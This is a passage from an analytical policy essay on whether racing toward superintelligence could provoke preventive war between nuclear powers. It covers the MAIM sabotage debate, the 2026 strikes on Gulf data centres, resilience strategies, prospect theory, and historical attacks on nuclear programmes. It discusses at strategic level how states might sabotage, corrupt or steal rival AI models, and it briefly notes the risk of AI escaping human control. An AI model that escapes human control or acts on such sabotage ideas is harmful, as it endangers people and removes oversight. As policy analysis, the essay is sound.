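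A lead could also be short. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even the first country to develop AGI may be less likely than it seems to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage would soon erase any lead. How long a lead seems likely to last also depends on who is behind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

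Nuclear deterrence therefore looks likely to survive if AI advances at a pace that lets rivals respond. An abrupt leap would make its survival much less certain. Either way, Fearon gives leaders good reason to doubt that they face subjugation, and that doubt can restrain them even if it is mistaken.

### When disbelief keeps the peace

Fearon's argument can prevent an attack only if leaders accept it. He thinks a leader who believed AI had improved the odds of a nuclear first strike succeeding would probably still not plan one in cold blood. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In such a crisis, a false belief that AI had made one side's weapons vulnerable could be as dangerous as a true one. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that countries afraid of losing their nuclear deterrent would take great risks to keep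 it.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may be less likely to start a preventive war, though the same complacency could lead them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may help governments prepare for it, but may also make an attack more likely. If advisers say little, they have to hope that powerful AI turns out to be stabilising.

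The trap is easier to avoid than it looks, because leaders can believe AI will be very capable without believing it would let a rival do much more. A government could expect superintelligence within a few years and take its dangers seriously, yet agree with Fearon that nobody could use it to conquer a nuclear power. This doubt would also last longer than ignorance of AI's abilities, which one impressive demonstration could end overnight, perhaps when a rival was already far ahead.

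*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than rely on winning a race. A country with such defences would have less to lose if its rival got ahead, even if its leaders fully believed in AI's power.

Uncertainty doesn't always hold leaders back. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI, when governments misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how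 near the danger is. The effect probably depends on what leaders are unsure about. They have more reason to wait if they doubt that AI can deliver dominance, but waiting can frighten them if they don't know how far a rival has got.

### Whether 2026 has changed what leaders believe

AI's rapid progress in 2026 has made it harder for governments to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In October, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to building AI.

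There is less evidence that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the history of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, that it can solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. That is a bold generalisation, but AI has progressed most easily on problems of this kind. A disarming nuclear strike is nearly the opposite, because no one can try one and measure the result. Parts of the task, such as recognising a launcher in a satellite image, are much easier to test.

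In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state held back as long as it put the chance of a large power shift below about 69 per cent. Suppose a government thinks that very powerful AI would have a 30 per cent chance of undoing nuclear deterrence. If it raises its estimate of the chance that such AI is coming from 50 to 95 per cent, its estimate of the chance of a large power shift rises from 15 to about 29 per cent, and it still waits. If it also comes to think that such AI would have an 80 per cent chance of undoing deterrence, that estimate reaches 76 per cent and it attacks. On these figures, advances in AI alone would not lead the government to attack, but it could attack if it also lost faith in nuclear deterrence.

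Official statements are weak evidence of which of these beliefs leaders hold. In September 2026 President Trump used his slogan that whoever wins AI wins, and claimed that the United States was "leading China, and all others". If he meant this literally, he believes his country has a valuable lead to protect, which is roughly the situation Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous. But a slogan doesn't show what risks a president would accept, and his government had let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. The new American habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" is even weaker evidence of what officials expect. Such statements may matter more for their effect in Beijing, if Chinese leaders take them at face value.

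Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security figures, none of whom felt confident about predicting AI's future. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. One interviewee said the problem was less a lack of information than a "visceral belief gap". The paper appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover any later changes in their views.

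### What crisis games can show

Researchers also use games to study how officials might act on their beliefs. *Algorithmic Stability* describes simulated crises between nuclear powers that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied what the players knew about how far a rival had built AI into its security institutions, and found that this had no observable effect on strategy.

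The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary discussion exercise. But the players faced a rival that used AI in its existing institutions, not one on the verge of superintelligence. The games also took place before most of the progress that might have alarmed them. The result fits the idea that officials don't automatically treat a rival's AI as a reason to change course, but it can't show what they would do if they expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage.

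RAND's exercises on the "day after AGI" come closer to that situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, in which participants faced an acute crisis for American security and had to work out what it implied, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Players don't have to live with the retaliation they provoke, so their choices may be bolder or more careless than a real government's.

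## Whether attacking an AI programme would work, and whether the threat deters

A government that believes a rival's AI would leave it helpless still needs a workable way to stop the rival. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made the best-known argument that such a way exists. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that sought sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

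The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can see when a state is making a bid for dominance.
2. They can disable the project in time.
3. They would rather risk a conflict than submit to the winner.
4. The leading state knows this and would rather slow down than fight.

If all four conditions are met, each side holds back. But a leading state might doubt the threat or accept it, and then there is both sabotage and a race. The claim that states would sabotage a rival is therefore separate from the claim that fear of sabotage would restrain racing.

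Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put rough numbers on the argument in a review for the institute, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would act and delay the American effort by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The estimates are one person's judgements, but they show the gap between sabotage working and sabotage making the United States back down. They imply a 42 per cent chance of effective Chinese sabotage, and the United States would carry on anyway in two-fifths of those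 cases.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven things that made nuclear deterrence stable, including an unmistakable trigger, a clear culprit and weapons that survive a first strike. They find each one missing or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. Rivals would disrupt a project because they feared it, much as the United States has tried to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, although prevention is the more accurate word. Their reply removes the worry about surviving a first strike, but it does not show that rivals could recognise a dangerous project or stop it.

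### Recognising a bid for dominance

A government that threatens to act if its rival goes too far has to give the rival some idea of what counts as too far. Proponents of such threats mainly suggest drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would clearly be justified if a rival set a huge number of AI systems to work engineering the next generation.

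Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development moves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A leading state could use salami slicing, advancing in steps each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds in *Refining MAIM* that this red line comes dangerously late. AI systems that write software unaided are ordinary commercial products, and systems that could produce a decisive weapon may be only a short step beyond them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. A rival that needed three months to notice the recursion and three more to decide would still have time to act if it took a year, but would notice too late if it took six weeks.

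They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down near NATO territory, but is still more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. These examples suggest that vague threats can deter acts a state seldom needs to commit, but companies have strong commercial reasons to automate AI research every day.

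Events in 2026 fit the critics' prediction fairly well. Even when coding agents became crucial to building AI, as Rendall and colleagues noted, no government openly attacked a rival's programme. Perhaps nobody had yet crossed the line, since people still directed the research. But Wildeford and Delaney expected that a gradual approach to the line would make a response difficult.

Software progress is also hard to see from outside. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Abecassis points out that a model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Even the developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and they can improve a finished model considerably through further training or better tools. A foreign intelligence service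 has to judge all this partly by interpreting what the developers say to one another.

Proponents think spying can fill much of the gap, because security at most AI companies is lax. Delaney agrees that China can probably track technical work inside American projects, but he is less sure that it would understand what it found. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might have good information about a project and still dismiss it.

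Inspections would help, and the original proposal suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only with the inspections it is demanding. It could threaten something else the rival values, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

He would move the red line back to things outsiders can observe more easily, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. That would leave more time to respond, but it would also mean deterring the development of advanced AI altogether and delaying its benefits, which few governments would accept today.

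### Stopping a programme for long enough

The proponents make a stronger case that AI development is vulnerable. Frontier models depend on hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that a company can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against attacks and supply cuts would take time and money that the leading state would rather spend on AI.

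Critics reply that an attack could damage an AI programme without stopping it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild a ruined data centre, move the work to another one or spread it across many. A determined state might also hide its data centres, or bury them despite the expense. Tampering with a model in training may also fail. Abecassis explains that developers track a model's performance closely, so they would probably notice a problem and go back to the last sound copy.

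He also draws a lesson from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Although famous as a success, it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack on AI chips disabled the same share, and progress is proportional to computing power, six months of work would take about three weeks longer. Destroying half the chips would double the time to a year.

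Abecassis also describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in an exercise decide for themselves how well an imaginary attack works.

A delay could still be enough, because the saboteur only needs to prevent a large gap from opening. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. If that were the whole lead, a six-month delay would erase it.

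Timing matters much more once AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and then does research at ten times the ordinary speed for two months before a rival halts it. The leader has made 20 months' worth of progress and the rival two, so the lead has grown to 24 months. A six-month halt reduces the lead only to 18 months. Sabotage therefore works best early, when there is the least evidence that it is necessary.

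Theft might work better than destruction. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. The thief would catch up at once in software, although Delaney notes that China might still have too few chips to make full use of a stolen model. He also suggests that a saboteur could corrupt a model or merely claim to have done so. If the claim were believable, the leading state might not dare to use its best AI for military purposes, which would weaken its bid for dominance.

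### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

The Gulf war of 2026 provides the first real evidence about physical attacks. Iran hit three Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in March, and an attack about a month later damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate military targets. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe these events in *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute in June. The target list named dozens of individual facilities, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents 2026).

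Vogt and Kollars explain why such places attract attackers. They are large, expensive and fixed in place, and they need local electricity, water and data connections, which an enemy can also hit. One strike harms every organisation that relies on the site. The Amazon attacks, for example, disrupted banks and payment platforms.

This lends some support to the case for MAIM. Its proponents had said in advance that states could physically disable data centres, and Iran, a middling military power, then did so against sites belonging to one of the world's richest companies. But Vogt and Kollars describe damage to regional digital services and mention no setback to the training of a frontier model. Iran also struck nearby countries while the United States was already attacking it, so it had less to lose from escalation than China would have if it struck Texas in peacetime.

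Analysts disagree about how vulnerable data centres elsewhere are. War on the Rocks published the view that, after the strikes in the Gulf and Ukraine's attacks on Moscow, no data centre can count on distance alone for safety. Vogt and Kollars think that domestic American and Chinese sites have some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks. Both views can be right, because modern weapons can cross an ocean, but an attacker that uses them against a nuclear power's homeland has to expect a response.

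Iran's threat against the 18 companies is also a modest test of deterrence. Vogt and Kollars report that fear of attack had not fully scared investors away from the region, and that Saudi Arabia and Oman were still committing to very large data centres. Companies and governments kept building despite visible destruction nearby, though this is only loosely comparable to a threat meant to slow AI, because that was not Iran's aim.

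### Whether fear of sabotage would stop a race

The threat of sabotage might not deter a state from developing AI, even if the sabotage would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI development as by suffering a successful attack, because it loses the programme either way, so it might as well continue.

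Some arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Let success in the race be worth V to the leading state, let k be the cost of trying, and let s be the chance that sabotage ends the programme. Let H be any further harm that successful sabotage brings. Racing is then worthwhile if

(1 − s)V > k + sH

Suppose V is 100 and k is 10. If the state risks only its programme, H is zero, and the threat of sabotage deters the state only when the sabotage has a more than 90 per cent chance of succeeding. If sabotage would cause further harm and H is 50, a chance above 60 per cent is enough.

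A state can deter a rival by threatening to make its action fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or by threatening to make it suffer for acting, which they call deterrence by punishment. Abecassis argues that MAIM begins as denial but would probably have to rely on punishment, because sabotage can't guarantee failure and the gains from success are enormous. Punishment would mean threatening targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely. He allows that leaders who dislike risk might hold back even when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss, though leaders who fear subjugation might go ahead even when it doesn't.

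Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose slower methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it ignored a series of small attacks and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn how hostile it was. Hendrycks and Khoja expect few states would press on despite such a response. Their argument is plausible, but a threat that only slows a race achieves less than one that prevents it.

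Under the plan for gradual escalation, an attacker that wants its warnings understood also has to reveal itself and give up the protection of secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM works even if the victim can't tell who attacked it, since the risk of sabotage deters regardless of its source. Yet they also want early attacks to serve as warnings that a rival has crossed a line. A company whose cooling system fails for no apparent reason learns nothing about China's red lines.

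Fear of escalation could therefore deter the saboteur instead of the racer. Wildeford and Delaney point to the US nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, and Delaney notes that China has a history of "final warnings" that came to little. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, but most governments regard missile strikes on another country's civilian data centres as far outside normal conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change once officials understand the stakes.

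Delaney gives several reasons why the United States might still back down. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a settlement that left both countries secure would meet most American goals. China would probably have to limit its own development in return. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would likely retaliate.

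Rehman and colleagues also warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since states would fear one another's projects even if nobody had named the strategy. But a government that adopts MAIM has to prepare attacks, and a rival that discovers the preparations may conclude that an attack is coming. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

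### Preparing for the decision in Washington

Most of the debate over MAIM assumes that China would be the saboteur. The CNAS report that called for an exercise on stopping Chinese AGI considers China as the target instead. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the report.

Such an exercise might cover the options in the passages that Wilkins quotes. A state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", and such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also quotes the line "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

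Stokes also wants the United States to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, and to find technically sophisticated ways of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Such tracking would matter greatly to any decision to attack. He warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event, so a president could have to decide whether to attack without knowing whether China was close to AGI or had already achieved it.

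### Resilience and the AGI Rideout strategy

MAIM's proponents want AI projects to stay somewhat vulnerable and advise states not to protect them in ways rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists measures that would suit this approach, including putting data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and keeping security loose enough for rivals to see what is going on. Frelinger and Mueller recommend almost the reverse in their "AGI Rideout" strategy of resilience. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, a force that can survive a first strike gives the enemy less reason to launch one.

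Whether a government has reason to attack an AI programme depends partly on how likely the attack is to work. Suppose stopping the programme is worth 100 to the attacker, and retaliation would do it 50 in harm whether or not the attack works. If the attack has a 70 per cent chance of working, the attacker gains 20 on average and has a reason to strike. If spare capacity and better protection cut that chance to 40 per cent, the attacker loses 10 on average and does better to hold back.

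The same protection also makes racing safer. In the earlier example, with further harm of 50, a 70 per cent chance of sabotage deters the leading state, but a 40 per cent chance does not. Hardening a programme can therefore both prevent an attack and encourage a race. Frelinger and Mueller openly accept part of this drawback because they aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however fast it comes, rather than to slow the race.

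Defences against AI-enabled weapons, the other half of their strategy, avoid the trade-off because a well-defended country gains less by attacking its rival's programme. If that gain fell from 100 to 60, an attack with a 70 per cent chance of success would no longer justify losses of 50, even though the target was as exposed as before. But defences can also alarm a rival if they look good enough to protect a country that plans to attack.

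The most dangerous time may be while a state is still building its protection. That takes years, and a rival that sees its chance of a successful attack falling from 70 to 40 per cent has a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily fortified race would cause panic. Adding spare capacity and repair crews would probably alarm a rival less than moving frontier training into a mountain, because it would hide less of what the programme is doing.

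Resilience could also make losing the race less frightening. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes. Leaders who believed that would have less reason to treat a rival's breakthrough as their last chance to act.

Soon after the first Gulf strikes, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urged governments to spread data centres out and treat them as critical infrastructure. But companies are building some of their largest sites where land and energy are cheap, which concentrates more US computing power in a few places that an enemy could hit. Modern War Institute lists an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana and a proposed site in Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station.

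## The cost of escalation and leaders' attitudes to risk

The calculations so far have mostly compared the average results of attacking and waiting. Leaders may also care how bad the worst result could be. If a rival has nuclear weapons, a state that attacks its AI programme could end up losing its own cities, and a leader might refuse to take even a small chance of that. But leaders who think they are already losing sometimes take dangerous gambles. No government is known to have faced this choice over superintelligence, so the best evidence comes from how governments have treated rivals' nuclear programmes.

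### Average costs and the fear of ruin

A leader might reject an attack because it would leave the country worse off on average. A risk-averse leader might reject even an attack that would not do so, because the leader dislikes gambling with so much at stake.

Suppose a country's wealth and security are worth 100. If it lets its rival pull ahead, it is certain to be left with 90. If it attacks, it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that leaves it with nothing. Both choices leave it with 90 on average, so a government that looked only at averages would have no preference, but a risk-averse government would wait.

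Economists usually represent risk aversion by making each extra unit of wealth worth less than the one before. If a government values each outcome at its square root, waiting is worth about 9.5 and attacking is worth 9. The government would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 19 to avoid the gamble. It would refuse to attack if the chance of nuclear war exceeded about 5 per cent, while a government that compared only average outcomes would refuse above 10 per cent. If the chance is 7 per cent, only risk aversion prevents the attack.

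Risk aversion is a reason to wait only if waiting is safer. Suppose the rival might use superintelligence to overthrow the government, so that waiting carries a 15 per cent chance of ruin and otherwise does no harm. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of ruin would then be better for any government, however much it disliked risk.

### Why leaders who expect to lose may gamble

Psychologists have found that people's attitude to risk depends on whether they think they are facing a gain or a loss. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between hypothetical sums of money. Four-fifths preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, although the gamble was worth more on average. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, although it cost more on average. Prospect theory explains this by assuming that people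 judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now or think they ought to have.

When the chance of a loss was very small, however, most people preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Kahneman and Tversky inferred that people give too much weight to small probabilities, which helps explain why they buy insurance.

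Under the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a typical person would accept a certain loss of 10 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, but would take an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 to avoid a certain loss of 80. A leader who expects a modest setback is therefore likely to be cautious about nuclear war, while one who sees subjugation as nearly certain might risk it despite poor odds.

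Rose McDermott applied prospect theory to American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). By April 1980 Iran had held American hostages for more than five months, and President Jimmy Carter's position at home was getting worse. He approved a complicated rescue mission, which failed and killed eight servicemen. In the Suez crisis of 1956, by contrast, President Eisenhower thought things were going well and refused to support his allies' attack on Egypt.

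Jack Levy, who did much to bring prospect theory into political science, argued in several papers that people adjust to gains faster than to losses. After one state takes something from another, both may therefore see it as theirs and take risks to keep or regain it. American leaders who had come to see their country's lead in AI as normal might experience Chinese progress as a loss, even if the United States was still advancing. This may also help explain Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

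Levy also warned that the theory is hard to test outside a laboratory. Researchers can tell a volunteer what counts as a loss, but they usually have to infer a president's reference point. If they infer it from the president's risky behaviour, the explanation is circular. Governments also decide in groups, with enormous stakes and unknown probabilities.

Dale Copeland made a similar prediction about declining states without relying on psychology. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argued that great powers usually start major wars when they are militarily strong but expect a deep and unavoidable decline. Germany in 1914 is one of his main cases. He thinks that when there are only two great powers, even a declining state that is no stronger than its rival may attack, because it doesn't have to worry about a third power taking advantage.

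In Copeland's theory, rational leaders go to war only when it looks better for their country's security than waiting. Prospect theory allows for a leader who fights even when war looks worse than waiting. Under both theories, a strong state that is losing its lead is more dangerous than a satisfied one.

### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes resemble advanced AI programmes in that both promise a large shift in power, take years, and are only partly visible to rivals. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider it if the two countries had fought before, if the country with the programme was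 highly autocratic, and if the two had different foreign policy interests. Fox and colleagues later re-ran their published analysis and obtained the same figure for earlier fighting, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941. Most took place during wars already under way, including Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr. He also describes seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's programme but did not, including Egypt and Israel in 1967 and the United States and North Korea in 1994.

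In their statistical study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from targeting nuclear programmes, and that concern about international condemnation did not seem to matter either. This counts against the idea that fear of escalation explains restraint. But their data include governments that only considered an attack as well as those that carried one out, so a government that planned a strike and abandoned it because of the danger is still counted as willing to consider one.

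Individual cases suggest that the likely costs of an attack can deter governments. Fuhrmann reports that Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Fear of international condemnation was one reason for India's restraint in the 1980s. Fuhrmann also thinks military costs helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. Most plausibly, a sense of threat leads governments to consider an attack, and the likely costs then help determine whether they carry it out.

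### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

The best-documented case of a government considering an attack and holding back is the American response to China's nuclear programme, which produced its first test in October 1964. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the defence secretary options for making China accept a nuclear test ban. These ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of declassified records.

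President John F. Kennedy was keen to act against China's nuclear programme. One adviser recalled that he expected a Chinese test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, also cite an official who heard him wonder aloud about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy the nuclear sites. His government asked the Soviet Union to help put pressure on China, but the Soviets refused. It also discussed the programme with Taiwan, whose commandos might have raided Chinese facilities.

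In April 1964, five months after Kennedy's death, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson completed a study of the options for attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought American bombers would need too many sorties to destroy them. Taiwan's air force was too weak, and the United States had no suitable agents in China. Taiwan could drop a 100-man sabotage team, which might badly damage a facility without destroying it. Even a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground. In the meantime it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

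Robert Johnson also doubted that the danger justified such risks. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power in Asia little, because the United States could strike China without China being able to strike back at American territory. George Rathjens, an arms control official, disagreed later in the year, arguing that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He also thought an attack would do more to keep other countries from building bombs than Johnson had concluded in his study.

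On 15 September 1964 the senior advisers of the new president, Lyndon Johnson, concluded that it was better to let China carry out a nuclear test than to launch an unprovoked attack. Johnson agreed. They kept open the options of attacking if war with China broke out for other reasons and of approaching Moscow again. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

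Burr and Richelson give most weight to President Johnson's wish to avoid a war with China, which also led him to limit the fighting in Vietnam. He was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, but they can't say how much that mattered. His fear of escalation seems real, but it was easier to act on because the threat now looked tolerable. We therefore can't tell from this case whether risk aversion would have been enough to hold him back if he had shared Kennedy's alarm.

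The intelligence was also poor. In August 1964 American analysts predicted that China would not test a nuclear bomb before the end of the year. They assumed the bomb would use plutonium, and they knew of only one possible plutonium reactor. But China had been enriching uranium since January at a plant the analysts thought was behind schedule. Bombing the suspected reactor that summer would probably not have stopped the test.

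The consequences were milder than Kennedy had feared. China did not use its bomb to attack its neighbours, and Burr and Richelson think the test may have hastened the later improvement in US-Chinese relations.

Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that individual leaders matter, using the change from Kennedy to Johnson as evidence. Both presidents faced the same Chinese nuclear programme and had many of the same advisers, but Kennedy pursued the use of force much further. Whitlark traces this difference to beliefs that leaders hold before they take office about whether the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous in general and whether a particular enemy can be deterred. Because these beliefs predate the decision, they can't simply be excuses for it.

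The comparison between Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson is imperfect. Kennedy died before the planner Robert Johnson had finished studying the costs of an attack, whereas a summary of the planner's views reached Lyndon Johnson. Whitlark's argument is also better at explaining which leaders consider force than which leaders use it, since neither president attacked.

A similar difference appeared in 2007, when Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. In his memoir, as quoted by Fuhrmann, Bush wrote that the Air Force could destroy it with "no sweat" but that he feared "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Olmert ordered Israeli aircraft to bomb it that September, and few governments objected. Both leaders were judging the same target, but Israel was much closer to it and had fought Syria several times.

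### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

China already had nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union considered attacking its nuclear facilities in 1969, so this case is closer to a contest between two nuclear-armed AI powers. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites.

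The United States gave no encouragement, and the Soviet Union did not strike. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border talks opened the following month. Fuhrmann counts this as a case of serious planning, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant to carry out the threat. Moscow may have wanted mainly to frighten China into negotiating.

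If Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking China, they had several reasons to hold back. They could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, and an attack might have started a long war against the most populous country in the world. China's arsenal was tiny compared with theirs, so their restraint may be evidence that even a few nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger state. But the threat of a long conventional war could have had the same effect.

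### Osirak and the dispute over what it achieved

Before bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Israel tried to delay it by pressing France, which was supplying the reactor, and by using covert action. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services advised against an air raid. Prime minister Menachem Begin went ahead before the reactor had started up, because bombing it later might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

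Begin seems to have believed that waiting could lead to Israel's destruction. Afterwards he said that if Israel had stood by, "Another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people". He also had less reason to fear retaliation than a leader facing a nuclear power would. Iraq was already fighting Iran, and the raid needed to destroy only one site. Both his fear of waiting and the limited danger of attacking favoured an attack, so we can't infer from the raid how much risk he would have accepted.

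Supporters of the raid on Osirak have long argued that it kept Iraq from getting the bomb, and France's refusal to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards is some evidence for this. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found a more mixed effect. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route, but it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite much inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme.

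Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience it would need if it later obtained a more suitable reactor, not to produce plutonium for weapons, according to *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief also by Braut-Hegghammer. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have started a serious weapons programme without the raid, but the new evidence makes the raid a poor model of lasting prevention.

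The brief also suggests that the result of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state with little nuclear technology may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to do so after being attacked. If AI works the same way, an attack on the United States or China would be less promising than one on a less advanced state, because both have the researchers and industry to start again.

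### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied. Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. It had also spread its nuclear programme over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the expertise to rebuild.

Iran and Israel attacked each other's territory directly in April and October 2024. By 2025, Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group Iran relied on to deter an Israeli attack. These events added the history of direct violence that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found important and made retaliation less frightening.

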